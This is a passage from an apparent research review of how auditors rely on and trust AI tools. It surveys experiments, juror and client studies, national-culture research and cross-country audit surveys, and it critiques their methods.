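Inspection can also lead firms to buy more software. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) describes 16 matters that the FRC handled through "constructive engagement", in which it works with a firm to correct problems without a full investigation. Seven involved weak journal entry testing. Common causes included poor documentation and auditors not challenging management enough, and the remedies included closer supervision and upgraded data analytics tools. A better tool would help with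 journal entry testing but wouldn't by itself make auditors challenge management.

Experiments show that accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else, can raise or lower reliance on an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers in the United States to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, while others had to report its value on a business loan application that a lender would review.

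After giving an estimate, participants received advice from either an estate agent or an algorithm. The advice was always 6% below their first estimate. Half of them also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the actual sale price. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

Without the accuracy rate, people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when reporting to a lender, so accountability seems to have increased their reliance on it. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people expect others to see an algorithm as objective. In a supplementary experiment, participants told to aim for objectivity favoured the algorithm over the agent more strongly than those told to aim for accuracy.

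People reporting to a lender relied more on the algorithm when they didn't know the accuracy rate, but more on the human agent when they did. Knowing the rate raised the weight they gave the agent from 0.58 to 0.79, while the algorithm's weight barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.70. The researchers think that people who have to justify a decision pay more attention to the 10% of cases in which the adviser is wrong, and forgive a person more readily than a machine.

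Auditors may need to see a tool's performance record to calibrate their trust in it, but those under pressure to justify themselves could respond more to a specialist's good record than to an AI system's equally good one.

The evidence for this pattern is modest. The main test examined whether the effect of the accuracy rate depends on both the adviser and the type of decision, and its p-value was 0.02 one-tailed, or just under 0.05 two-tailed. The experiment also put only slightly more pressure on participants in the loan condition, who rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell. Auditors have to justify their work to reviewers and inspectors, and their careers partly depend on it, so they could respond much more strongly or in a different way.

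Research closer to auditing suggests that inspection lowers reliance. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite work in which people making reporting decisions discounted algorithms, especially when the risk of inspection was high. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which auditors who heard second-hand about specialists' errors became more sceptical of AI evidence than of human evidence. A well-publicised inspection finding about one firm's AI tool could therefore make auditors at other firms distrust their own tools.

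These results may differ because people have different ideas of what their audience wants. Someone who expects a lender to value objectivity can use an algorithm as protection, while an auditor who expects an inspector to demand an explanation may see it as a risk. If so, a regulator could raise reliance just by stating what documentation it will accept. That would help where auditors had been avoiding good tools out of fear, but it would not help them recognise wrong outputs.

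### Jurors and negligence

When an auditor misses a misstatement, investors or creditors may sue for negligence, claiming the auditor took less care than a competent professional would have. If courts are more likely to blame auditors who used AI, fear of lawsuits should make auditors rely on it less.

*The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a conference paper on auditor liability, found that jurors were more likely to judge auditors negligent when AI had performed an audit procedure than when people had. The difference was greater for complex tasks, and the researchers attribute it to jurors considering the AI-based approach less trustworthy. The published summary gives only the direction of these effects, so their practical importance is unclear.

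Even a moderate difference in verdicts could discourage firms from using a better tool. Suppose a manual procedure misses a misstatement in 5% of audits and an AI tool in 3%, and every miss leads to a lawsuit. If jurors found negligence in 40% of the manual cases and 70% of the AI cases, firms would lose lawsuits over 2% of audits with the manual procedure (0.05 × 0.4) and 2.1% with the AI tool (0.03 × 0.7), even though the AI tool would prevent two-fifths of the misses.

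Jurors don't always hold AI against an auditor, though. Godewatta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Libby and Witz in which apparent conflicts of interest hurt auditors less with jurors when the auditors had used AI, because using it made them seem more objective. AI may therefore help an auditor accused of being too close to the client and harm one accused of using a poor method.

Fear of lawsuits could also make auditors take an AI tool's warnings very seriously but give little weight to its results when it finds no problem. If a tool flags a fraudulent sale and the auditor dismisses the warning, the tool's record would be strong evidence against the auditor. Auditors therefore have reason to follow up flags, even ones they consider false. They also have reason to check items the tool passes, since WPK warns that auditors may be liable if they adopt incorrect AI results without checking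 them.

This prediction is about auditors, but the experiments tested jurors. Auditors may not know how jurors react to AI, and junior staff in particular may worry more about the next review than about a lawsuit several years later.

### How clients respond to AI evidence

Auditors who expect clients to resist AI evidence, as those in the loan-loss experiment did, have a reason to discount it. Experiments with financial executives suggest that this resistance depends on the client and the situation.

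Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes a study in which Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie asked 115 financial executives to consider a fictional company's patent, which the auditor thought was worth less than the company had recorded. Of the executives, 62% were chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers. The researchers varied whether the company had used AI or human specialists for its estimate, and whether the auditor had used AI or people.

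When the company used AI, executives accepted an adjustment $1,045,391 larger if the auditor also used AI than if the auditor relied on people. When the company used only people, executives considered the auditor's AI estimate about as reasonable as a human one. Goizueta Business School reports that executives accepted larger adjustments because they thought the auditor's figure was more accurate. Estep suggests that a company's use of AI signals to its managers that AI is an acceptable way to make estimates.

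Client resistance should therefore become a weaker reason for auditors to discount AI as more companies use it in their accounts. But if a company and its auditor use similar models trained on similar data, both could make the same mistake, and the executives' greater confidence would be misplaced.

Godewatta and colleagues examined how executives respond when an auditor proposes a larger adjustment than they expected. They recruited 100 executives at listed American companies to play the finance chief of an energy company. The auditor proposed reducing the value of the company's patents by $8 million, based on work by either an AI system or human specialists. Some participants had expected an adjustment of $7 million to $9 million, and others $3 million to $5 million.

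Before negotiating, the executives stated their opening offer, the adjustment they hoped to agree on and the most they would accept. The table gives the averages in millions of dollars.

| Client's expectation and position | Auditor used AI | Auditor used human specialists |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjustment within expected range** | | |
| Opening offer | 4.95 | 3.30 |
| Goal | 6.06 | 4.50 |
| Limit | 6.71 | 5.85 |
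| **Adjustment larger than expected** | | |
| Opening offer | 3.68 | 4.34 |
| Goal | 4.53 | 5.19 |
| Limit | 5.20 | 6.02 |

Executives conceded more to AI evidence when the adjustment was within the range they expected, and more to human evidence when it was larger. The first result is stronger, because all three differences in the top half of the table remain significant with two-tailed tests. In the bottom half, only the difference in limits remains significant, with a p-value just under 0.05. The differences in goals and opening offers could more easily be due to chance.

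The researchers attribute the results in the bottom half to credibility. When the adjustment was larger than expected, executives rated the credibility of AI evidence at 6.0 out of 10 and of human evidence at 7.8. When the adjustment was within the expected range, the two ratings were almost the same. But participants gave these ratings after stating their positions, so some may have been justifying those positions. Only 73 of the 100 participants correctly remembered whether the evidence came from AI or people, although excluding the other 27 produced similar results.

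An auditor could make a large adjustment less surprising by telling the client early that it is likely and explaining the AI's main assumptions. The danger is that the auditor instead reduces the adjustment to fit the client's expectations.

Clients could also give auditors a commercial reason to defend a tool. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes guidance the FRC published in November 2026 on sharing insights from AI with audited companies. One risk is that an auditor who shares insights from technology the client lacks may appear to be demonstrating it to win future work. The FRC is concerned about independence, but the same incentive could also increase reliance, because an auditor who has just impressed a client with a tool may be reluctant to admit that its latest estimate is wrong.

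### What could differ between countries

Most of this behavioural evidence comes from single-country studies, so it suggests possible causes of national differences but doesn't show that those differences exist. The executives in Godewatta's experiment and the online workers in Aghazadeh's were all in the United States, and neither experiment compared people under different laws. National culture may also affect how people respond to the same law.

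The evidence on jurors is especially hard to apply elsewhere. Judges decide negligence claims against auditors in Germany, and almost always do in England. They may care less than jurors about whether an AI-based method seems trustworthy and more about whether the auditor followed professional standards. German law also caps the damages auditors owe for ordinary negligence in a statutory audit. The cap should weaken the effect of liability on reliance, whether that effect is to increase reliance or reduce it.

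International firms may reduce national differences by using the same tools and tests everywhere. The FRC's 2025 review found that most of the six firms applied approval policies set by their global networks. Some British firms did little or no further testing of tools that their networks had approved, while two required a British "owner" and a separate approval in the UK. Auditors in Frankfurt and London could therefore be relying on the same tests of the same tool, despite their different national guidance.

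One country's rules can also affect auditors elsewhere through group audits, in which one auditor is responsible for auditing the accounts of a parent company and its foreign subsidiaries. British group auditors may ask teams abroad to use a particular tool. If those teams use a tool that neither the global network nor the British firm has approved, the group auditor generally has to review how the foreign firm tested it. A British inspector's expectations could therefore affect how far an auditor in another country relies on AI.

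## How national culture may affect trust in AI

Even under identical laws, auditors in two countries might respond differently to the same AI tool, because people learn from those around them how to treat authority, rules and the unknown. Researchers usually compare these habits using national scores. The best known come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who began with surveys of IBM staff and rated countries from about 0 to 100 on several dimensions. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026) use these scores in *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, but acknowledge that Hofstede's model relies on historical data from one company and treats culture as static.

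### What the cultural measures predict

Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) lists Hofstede's scores for ten European countries, including 23 for Denmark, 35 for the UK, 65 for Germany and 93 for Poland. An auditor who dislikes uncertainty might avoid an AI estimate that nobody can explain. But the same auditor could find a precise figure from a tool the firm has approved reassuring, because a provision for unpaid debts is uncertain with or without AI.

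Whether uncertainty avoidance raises or lowers auditors' trust in AI may depend on written procedures. In the University of Groningen's *More attention to cultural differences would help auditors rebuild public trust* (2010), Olof Bik explains that Dutch auditors tend to focus on the intention of a rule, while German auditors prefer detailed procedures. He adds that people in countries less able to cope with uncertainty hold on to rules. Auditors in such countries might therefore rely heavily on a tool that their firm's manual requires, and hardly at all on one that isn't in the manual. High uncertainty avoidance would then predict a stronger response to the firm's approval of a tool, rather than higher or lower trust in AI generally.

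Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal. Where it is high, a junior auditor may not question an AI output that the partner has endorsed. But the junior may also ignore a correct warning from the tool if the partner dismisses it, because software has no rank. So power distance predicts deference to senior people, and its effect on reliance depends on whether those people accept the AI's output.

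A junior who finds an error in the tool's work also has to tell somebody. *The Effect of Junior Auditors' Trust in Superiors and Communication Modes* (Li, Giambatista and Boyle, 2025) reports an experiment with 150 junior auditors from the United States and China, in which greater trust in superiors made juniors more willing to speak up. Juniors who trust their manager might therefore report a tool's mistakes even in a hierarchical office.

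Individualism is a preference for personal autonomy over group cohesion. Individualistic auditors are likely to give advice less weight because they want to reach their own conclusions. In collectivistic countries, those with low individualism scores, people may accept advice partly to stay on good terms with the adviser. This reason doesn't apply to advice from an AI system. Auditors in these countries might therefore give a human specialist's evidence a lot of weight and an AI system's much less. If so, they would rely on advice more than individualistic auditors do in general, but also show stronger algorithm aversion.

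Tightness, a concept from a separate line of research, is how strictly a society enforces its norms. Auditors in tight cultures are more likely to do what others expect, so they would rely on AI more if their firm expects them to use its AI tools, and less if it expects them to repeat the work by hand. Auditors everywhere already have to follow strict standards, which reviewers and inspectors enforce, so national tightness may affect them less than it affects people in occupations with looser norms.

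### Evidence on auditors

The closest evidence comes from two experiments in *Auditors’ Reliance on Decision Aids Revisited*. Staff auditors from the United States, France and Japan analysed a case of management fraud using a computerised decision aid. The experiments examined whether uncertainty avoidance and a disposition towards logical thinking affected how far the auditors relied on the aid.

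Differences in logical thinking could matter because a decision aid is built on a particular way of reasoning. Ohio State University's *Cultural differences affect decision making, study finds* describes research in which Americans made decisions by pitting attributes against each other to see which mattered more. The researchers considered this contrary to Japanese culture, which they described as more inclined to avoid conflict. An aid that weighs risk factors against each other might therefore seem natural to an American auditor but odd to a Japanese one. The theory of technology dominance similarly predicts that experienced people rely more on an aid whose method resembles their own. On this account, a Japanese auditor could under-rely on an American tool without distrusting machines.

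The paper's abstract doesn't state the results, so the experiments are mainly useful as an example of how to study the question. Three countries are also too few to isolate one cultural trait. France and Japan both score higher on uncertainty avoidance than the United States, but if their auditors relied more on the aid, the cause could equally be their training, their experience with such software or their familiarity with the case.

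A survey published in 2025 asked 212 auditors at Indonesian accounting firms about their use of audit technology. The researchers measured national culture with Hofstede's dimensions, along with factors such as organisational support, ease of use and AI. They reported that every relationship they had predicted was statistically significant, including the one between national culture and the use of audit technology.

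A survey in one country can't show an effect of national culture. Indonesia has a single score for uncertainty avoidance, so that score can't explain why some of the 212 auditors use more technology than others. The survey can only have measured differences in personal values among Indonesian auditors. These may well matter. For example, Indonesian auditors who are uncomfortable with ambiguity may use less audit software than their colleagues. But it wouldn't follow that auditors in Indonesia use less of it than auditors in Denmark, where people are more comfortable with ambiguity on average. Researchers would have to survey auditors in many countries to find that out.

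*Enhancing audit quality* (Chatmi, Elasri and Ronquillo, 2025) has the same limit. It surveyed auditors at prominent French firms about trust and the adoption of AI, and found differences among them. Women, for instance, emphasised AI's effect on audit quality, while men focused on its technological aspects. Comparing these answers with those from the German Big Four survey or the Indonesian one wouldn't help much in identifying the effect of national culture, because the three surveys asked different questions about different tools.

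### Managers in tight and loose cultures

Research on company managers covers more countries. Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026), in *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, gave 172 managers in seven countries written scenarios about strategic decisions supported by AI. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on the AI, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI* explains that clearly defined rules, hierarchies and norms shape how people in these societies respond to AI recommendations. The published summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size.

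The 172 managers came from seven countries, an average of about 25 per country. If the researchers scored tightness by country, they had only seven values, however many managers they asked. A correlation between the seven countries' tightness and their average reliance would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Even if it did, tight countries could differ from loose ones in other ways that affect reliance, such as how widely companies already use AI.

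The finding about government endorsement is more interesting for auditing, because audit regulators now publish guidance on AI. If auditors are like these managers, a regulator's approval of AI would increase reliance more in a tight culture than in a loose one. But unlike managers choosing a strategy, auditors have a duty to gather evidence, and regulators that accept AI usually also tell them to check and document its outputs. An auditor who follows norms strictly might therefore use AI more often but accept fewer of its outputs unchecked.

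### Chinese and German students taking advice

The most careful measurement of reliance in two countries comes from a study of university students. Schultze and Chen gave 142 students in China and 149 in Germany a shorter version of their rainfall task, with 12 unnamed regions and advice from a simulated colleague. All the students received the same measurements and advice.

The Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the German students. The best average weight was again 0.5, so both groups relied on the advice too little. The German students most often ignored the colleague's estimate, while the Chinese students most often averaged it with their own.

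Higher reliance did not mean better judgement, though. The table shows how much the students changed the weight they gave to advice when one side had more measurements, and how much they should have changed it.

| Difference in information | Best change in weight | German students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague has six measurements instead of three | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Student has six measurements instead of three | −0.17 | −0.04 | No clear change |

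The German students were better than the Chinese students at adjusting their reliance to the quality of the advice, although they responded only about half as much as they should have to the colleague's extra measurements. An audit firm that looked only at average reliance would have missed this difference and judged the Chinese students better calibrated.

Individualism could explain the gap in the average weight given to advice, since Germany scores higher on it than China. Germany also scores higher on uncertainty avoidance, and people who dislike ambiguity may deal with a conflicting opinion by ignoring it. China scores higher on power distance, so the Chinese students might have worked harder to please the experimenter, and averaging takes more effort than keeping one's first answer. Schultze and Chen think this less likely, because the task was short and they paid bonuses for accuracy.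 They ruled out a difference in arithmetic skill, since both groups were equally good at averaging their own measurements. The German students were also about five years older on average, which could have made them more confident in their own judgement.

The task affects the weight people give to advice at least as much as the country does. In published research, the average weight of advice ranges from less than 20% to almost 80% across studies with German participants, and from 24% to 65% across studies with Chinese participants. A gap of seven percentage points between countries is small by comparison. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found no significant link between a country's individualism and the weight its people gave to advice, though Schultze and Chen argue that such large differences between studies could make a real effect hard to detect.

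They also criticise an earlier comparison of French and Japanese students by Mercier and colleagues. The Japanese students relied more on advice and more often adopted it completely. But some of the questions were about Western history, such as when the Empire State Building was finished, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. People take more advice on questions they find hard. An experiment on auditors could have the same flaw. If the case were based on American accounting rules, Japanese auditors might rely more on an AI tool than American auditors only because the case was harder for them.

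None of these students received advice from an AI system. Schultze and Chen told participants that a computer simulated the colleague, but also that it behaved like an average participant. The results are therefore about openness to another opinion, which is only part of trust in AI.

### Public trust, income and democracy

The largest international comparison is a survey of the general public by the University of Melbourne and the audit firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers 48,340 adults in 47 countries, surveyed online between November 2024 and January 2025. It reports separate indicators for the public and for employees. Its seven-item trust scale includes willingness to rely on information from an AI system and to share personal information with one. Attitudes to AI were more favourable in many emerging economies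 than in advanced ones.

Culture may not explain this pattern, because many emerging economies are not only less individualistic but also poorer, with younger populations and often different political systems. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the survey's country averages with a 0–10 democracy index. The table shows the difference in trust, on a 1–7 scale, associated with a democracy score five points higher.

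| What else the analysis takes into account | Difference in trust | Variation between countries explained | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.90 | 47% | Yes |
| Age, sex, education and income | −0.47 | 66% | No |
| AI knowledge, skills and training | −0.26 | 83% | Yes |
| All of these | −0.22 | 85% | No |

When analysed alone, democracy seems to account for nearly half of the differences in trust between countries, but its estimated effect shrinks by three-quarters once the other factors are included, and what remains could be due to chance. Analysing individualism or power distance alone could be misleading in the same way. The full analysis also uses 11 explanatory factors for only 47 countries, and Kiss and Rosa-García warn that adding many more would cause overfitting, where a model starts to fit chance differences.

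The results were firmer for two related attitudes, acceptance of AI and belief that it is trustworthy. Both were lower in more democratic countries, even when the analysis included all the other factors. Adding a measure of individualism didn't remove this link. One possible reason is that people who are used to opaque official decisions demand fewer explanations from machines. This might affect auditors less, because auditors in every country have to document why they accept evidence.

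Komatsu and her co-authors found a different pattern when they compared Hofstede's scores with an index of how ready 61 governments are to use AI in public services. Readiness had a correlation of 0.55 with individualism, −0.38 with power distance and −0.31 with uncertainty avoidance. Only the link with individualism remained significant when they analysed all six of Hofstede's dimensions together. They did not include national income, although rich countries tend to be more individualistic and can more easily afford computers and skilled staff. So individualistic countries may be better equipped for AI while their people trust it less, and individualism need not be the cause of either.

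Comparing countries with similar incomes and laws helps to separate culture from these other influences, but it can also remove part of culture's own effect. Wilczek and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. People in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry that AI would leave them with nobody to complain to if something went wrong. Those with this worry were more likely to want public policy to intervene. If such worries lead a country to regulate AI strictly, culture affects trust partly through regulation, and an analysis that holds regulation constant would miss that part of the effect.

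The survey's 7,855 respondents provide only nine different uncertainty avoidance scores, because Ireland and the UK have the same one. The survey can therefore show less about culture than its size suggests. It also predates ChatGPT, and people's worries about AI may have changed since.

### Why national averages don't describe individual auditors

*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the Melbourne–KPMG survey with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Across 38 countries, trust in AI tended to be lower where people trusted each other more. The correlation was −0.35, so interpersonal trust accounted for about 12% of the differences between countries in trust in AI. With so few countries, the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.60 to −0.03. A relationship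 found between countries can also be reversed between individuals.

The researchers favour a substitution hypothesis, in which people who can't depend on each other or on their institutions turn to AI instead. For example, an auditor might rely on an AI tool because the client's staff seem dishonest. However, the data are national averages, so they can't directly show why individuals trust AI.

Country averages can show the opposite pattern from the one found among individuals within each country. In a hypothetical country A, one person rates their trust in other people at 2 out of 7 and their trust in AI at 5, while another answers 4 and 6. In country B, one person answers 5 and 3, and another 7 and 4. Within each country, the person who trusts people more also trusts AI more. But country A averages 3 for trust in people and 5.5 for trust in AI, while country B averages 6 and 3.5. The averages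 suggest that people who trust others less trust AI more as a substitute, although nobody in either country is doing this.

Even when the pattern is the same, a manager can't reliably use national averages to predict which of two colleagues will trust AI more. In the rainfall experiment, the gap between the Chinese and German students was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the weights they gave the advice were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Chinese student would have relied on it more than a randomly chosen German student only about 62% of the time.

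Auditors also differ from the general population of their countries, because they have degrees and professional training and chose a job that is to check other people's figures. National averages can still help an international firm decide where to look for problems. For example, the firm could first test whether staff in its most hierarchical offices report a tool's errors. But researchers who want to explain why an auditor trusts a tool would do better to measure that auditor's own values than to use a national score.

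### Whether global firms override national culture

National culture may have little effect on auditors at the largest firms, which recruit similar graduates everywhere, train them in one method and give them the same software. O'Donnell and Prather-Kinsey (2010), in *Nationality and differences in auditor risk assessment*, tested this with auditors who worked for the same firm in the UK, France and the United States. Using identical case materials, the auditors all performed analytical procedures, which compare a client's figures with what an auditor would expect. Auditors from the three countries reached similar conclusions about the overall risk of misstatement, but differed in which accounts they thought were risky.

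Auditors who share a method may therefore agree on the general conclusion but differ in the work behind it. These differences could affect how they use AI. If a tool flags a client's inventory, an auditor who already considers inventory risky will probably investigate, while one who is worried about sales may dismiss the flag, even if both trust the tool equally.

Professional scepticism also seems to vary within firms. *The moderating effect of culture* reports an experiment at three of the Big Four firms in Australia and Egypt. Auditors assessed the risk of fraud and error in a hypothetical audit and judged whether management's explanations were true. Their scepticism differed significantly between the two countries in some situations, and the researchers concluded that auditors probably apply the same standards inconsistently even within one firm. In *The Behavior of Assurance Professionals*,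 Bik similarly found that cultural background leads people to interpret and apply rules differently. He partly validated his work inside an international accounting organisation.

Premature sign-off, in which an auditor marks a test as complete without finishing it, is close to over-reliance on AI. An auditor who approves an AI summary without opening the contract takes a similar shortcut. *Do European auditors' decisions reflect harmony* summarises seven articles on about 300 auditors in eight Western European countries, and covers premature sign-off. In an experiment with 200 partners and managers at four of the largest firms, the tendency to sign off early varied by country and was related to individualism and uncertainty avoidance.

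These studies weaken the claim that a global method removes national differences, but they don't show that culture causes the differences. Auditors in Cairo and Sydney work with different clients, courts and inspectors, and that experience could also affect how they judge a hypothetical case. The studies also concern audit judgement in general, not AI. *Effects of Differences in National Culture on Auditors' Judgments and Decisions*, a review of the research, lists confidence and judgements of risk and probability among the areas that culture is most likely to affect. AI tools often express their results as risk scores or probabilities, so auditors in different countries could interpret the same score differently. A firm could check this by giving staff in several offices the same scored contracts and asking which ones they would test.

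## Comparing auditors across countries

Few researchers have asked auditors in more than one country the same questions about AI, and the best recent data come from the public sector. Public-sector auditors examine governments' accounts and often judge whether governments spent the money well. They don't depend on fees from clients who can replace them, and they have much less reason to fear lawsuits from investors, so they may weigh the risks of AI differently from auditors at private firms.

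### National and regional auditors in Europe

*From sceptics to enthusiasts* (Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 557 external public auditors in Europe. Some worked for members of EUROSAI, an association of supreme audit institutions, which audit national governments. The others worked for members of EURORAI, the equivalent association for regional audit bodies.

The survey's scales covered the benefits auditors expected from AI, the effort they thought using it would take, the conditions that would help them use it, and their willingness to implement it. Technology-acceptance models typically cover these topics, so the auditors' answers are at best indirect evidence of trust.

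Auditors saw strong benefits in AI, particularly for automation, data analysis and text processing, but were only moderately willing to implement it. The researchers think this is because auditors also need to explain an output, trace its evidence and get enough support from their organisation. That is plausible, but auditors may also expect the change to create more work than it saves.

The researchers used k-means clustering to sort the auditors into sceptical, moderate and enthusiastic profiles. This method divides people into as many groups as the researcher chooses, placing each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own. When set to three, it produces three groups whether or not there are three distinct types of auditor. For example, if auditors' readiness for AI ranged evenly from 1 to 7, the method would split them at about 3 and 5. The profiles are therefore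 better evidence that auditors' views vary widely than that there are three kinds of auditor.

Alonso-Morales and colleagues found only a few differences between national and regional auditors. Willingness to implement AI was more closely linked to enabling conditions among regional auditors and to perceived effort among national ones. Regional bodies may have smaller budgets and fewer specialists, which would make support more important to them, but the survey doesn't establish the reason.

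The survey compares types of institution, so it can't show whether auditors in one country are more willing to use AI than those in another. Country differences could also have caused some of the differences between national and regional auditors, because the two groups probably contained different mixes of nationalities. Regional audit bodies are common in decentralised countries such as Germany and Spain, while many smaller countries have none. Comparing national and regional auditors within each country would avoid this problem.

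### Surveys of audit institutions

Other international surveys have questioned institutions instead of individual auditors. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, an OECD working paper by Heyaca and Pallotta, drew on consultations with 15 institutions across 14 countries and the European Union. It concluded that adoption was still at an early stage, with a gap between pilot projects and full use. According to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 67% of the institutions had a formal AI strategy, 80% had internal guidelines or policies, and 87% had at least one AI tool in production. With only 15 institutions, each one accounts for nearly seven percentage points in these figures.

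A survey by EUROSAI's working group on information technology seems to show much lower use. Alvar Nõuakas of Estonia's National Audit Office reports in the ECA Journal (2026) that only 20% of audit institutions had actively integrated AI into audit workflows, according to their chief information officers. More than half answered "planned but not yet initiated".

The 87% and 20% figures can both be right. An institution that regularly uses a single AI translation tool counts as having an AI tool in production, but its auditors may still do their main work as before. The OECD may also have consulted institutions that are more interested in AI than most.

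Supreme audit institutions elsewhere are similarly optimistic about AI. Egypt's audit institution surveyed more than 60 members of INTOSAI, the worldwide association of these institutions. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that 92% believed AI could enhance audit results and 90% were planning to integrate it. Respondents were also concerned about data quality, the transparency of algorithms, governance and staff's digital skills.

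These answers are poor evidence of auditors' trust, because whoever completes the form for an institution may be more enthusiastic about AI than the staff. Institutions interested in AI were probably also more likely to respond. An institution can also expect AI to improve audits in future without trusting any tool it has now.

Respondents in different countries may also have had very different tools in mind. Du describes an Indian audit that used AI to estimate tree heights from satellite images, a Kenyan pilot that reviews financial statements from over 9,000 public entities, and British auditors who use generative AI to help review board minutes. An institution's general opinion of "AI" could depend on which of these it has tried.

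Low use doesn't necessarily mean distrust either. Government auditors often handle confidential or classified files, which they may not be able to upload to a cloud service, however accurate it is. Nõuakas reports that at least five institutions in the EUROSAI group have responded by using secure environments to run open-weight models, which an organisation can download and operate itself.

He also warns that general-purpose tools may handle smaller languages poorly. If a tool misreads Estonian contracts more often than English ones, Estonian auditors should rely on it less than British auditors do. A survey might record this as a national difference in trust, even though both groups judged the tool correctly.

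### Private-sector auditors in several countries

Existing multi-country surveys of private-sector auditors are poorly suited to comparing countries. IDC's survey for Caseware covered six countries. IT Brief UK's *Audit firms step up AI adoption while seeking safeguards* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents said AI was embedded in their firm's strategy, widely used in some functions or undergoing pilot tests. This figure combines all six countries and three very different stages of adoption. About 600 of the 1,005 respondents were outside the United States, an average of about 120 in each of the other five countries. Even with random sampling, a percentage based on 120 people would have a margin of error of about nine points.

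The Ipsos survey for 13 accountancy institutes reached more countries, but its respondents were accountants in general. Anyone with the open link could answer, and Ipsos set no quotas. It received 124 completed questionnaires from the institute for England and Wales and 243 from Zambia's much smaller institute. Ipsos warns that the results aren't representative of the profession, so a difference between two institutes may only reflect which members chose to respond.

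In another survey, 443 people in Egypt and Jordan answered questions about audit technology and the role of AI. The researchers approached people who were easy to reach and asked them to pass the survey on (convenience and snowball sampling). If the survey spread through a technology-minded firm in one country and a traditional firm in the other, the two groups' answers would differ even if auditors in the two countries had the same views overall.

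Experiments could compare reliance more directly by giving auditors in several countries the same AI outputs and measuring how much they rely on them. No such experiment with private-sector auditors seems to have been published, apart from the older decision-aid experiments with American, French and Japanese auditors.

### Why results from China and Germany can't be ranked

Surveys from different countries can't reliably replace the missing direct comparisons. China has several recent studies of auditors and AI, and the Hamburg survey covers German auditors, but the studies differ in almost everything that affects the answers.

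The broadest Chinese survey is CPA Australia's *Study on Implementation of Digital Technology across Chinese Accounting Firms* (2024), a joint project with Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. It surveyed 905 accounting-firm staff in August and September 2023. Of these, 83.2% said their firm used digital audit technology, and AI was the tool they named most often at every stage of an audit. But only 17.0% named it for forming the audit opinion, a stage where respondents generally thought technology had little influence.

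The same project interviewed senior staff at nine Chinese firms, including the Chinese arms of several international networks, and asked whether they could trust audit work completed by software. Two trusted it completely, reasoning that the software would already have passed rigorous checks. The other seven stressed human review to varying degrees. Nine people are too few to represent a country, but their answers show how much opinions can vary within the same country.

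Wu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *AI Adoption in Auditing*, studied several branches of one Chinese accounting firm. Auditors were more willing to accept AI in joint audits, where more than one group of auditors works on the same accounts, when clients viewed it positively and regulation seemed supportive. Wu also found that psychological barriers contributed significantly to algorithm aversion, while functional barriers, such as doubts about a tool's practical value, mattered less. This agrees with the Dutch experiments on threats to auditors' self-image, but Wu's survey data can't establish cause and effect as experiments can.

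*AI-Enabled Audit Processes* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 600 auditors at the Chinese Big Four firms. The auditors answer it twice, which helps to establish whether changes in AI use come before changes in professional judgement. The published summary gives no results, so it can't show whether these auditors trust AI more or less than others.

The table sets these studies beside the German one.

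| Study | Who took part | Tool | What the study examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA Australia | 905 staff at Chinese accounting firms | Digital audit technology in general | Their firm's use of technology and its effects |
| Wu | Auditors at branches of one Chinese firm | AI in joint and general audits | Acceptance of AI and algorithm aversion |
| Hou and colleagues | 600 auditors at the Chinese Big Four | AI used in audits | Professional judgement and audit quality |
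| Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel | Staff at one German Big Four firm | One tool for checking management reports | Effectiveness, efficiency, trust and loss of skill |

A German auditor judging one familiar tool and a Chinese auditor judging "digital audit" are answering different questions. Even the Chinese respondents disagreed about what the term meant. Some junior staff counted Excel and small in-house programs as digital audit, while senior staff and partners rarely did. The 83.2% figure also measures whether a firm has the technology, not whether its auditors trust it.

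Comparing the Chinese 83.2% with the 66% in IDC's survey would be equally misleading. The Chinese question covered digital technology of any kind, while IDC asked about AI. The IDC survey is also more recent and included only senior people, but 59.2% of the Chinese respondents were junior.

Differences in the mix of ranks alone could create a large gap in measured trust between countries. In DataSnipper's 2026 survey, 79% of leaders trusted AI, compared with 50% of staff without managerial duties. Suppose these rates were the same in two countries. In a sample of only leaders from one country, 79% would trust AI, but in a sample from the other with the Chinese survey's mix of ranks, about 62% would (0.592 × 50 + 0.408 × 79, counting all senior staff as leaders). A reader might attribute the 17-point gap to culture, even though auditors of the same rank trusted AI at the same rate in both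 countries.

### Measurement invariance

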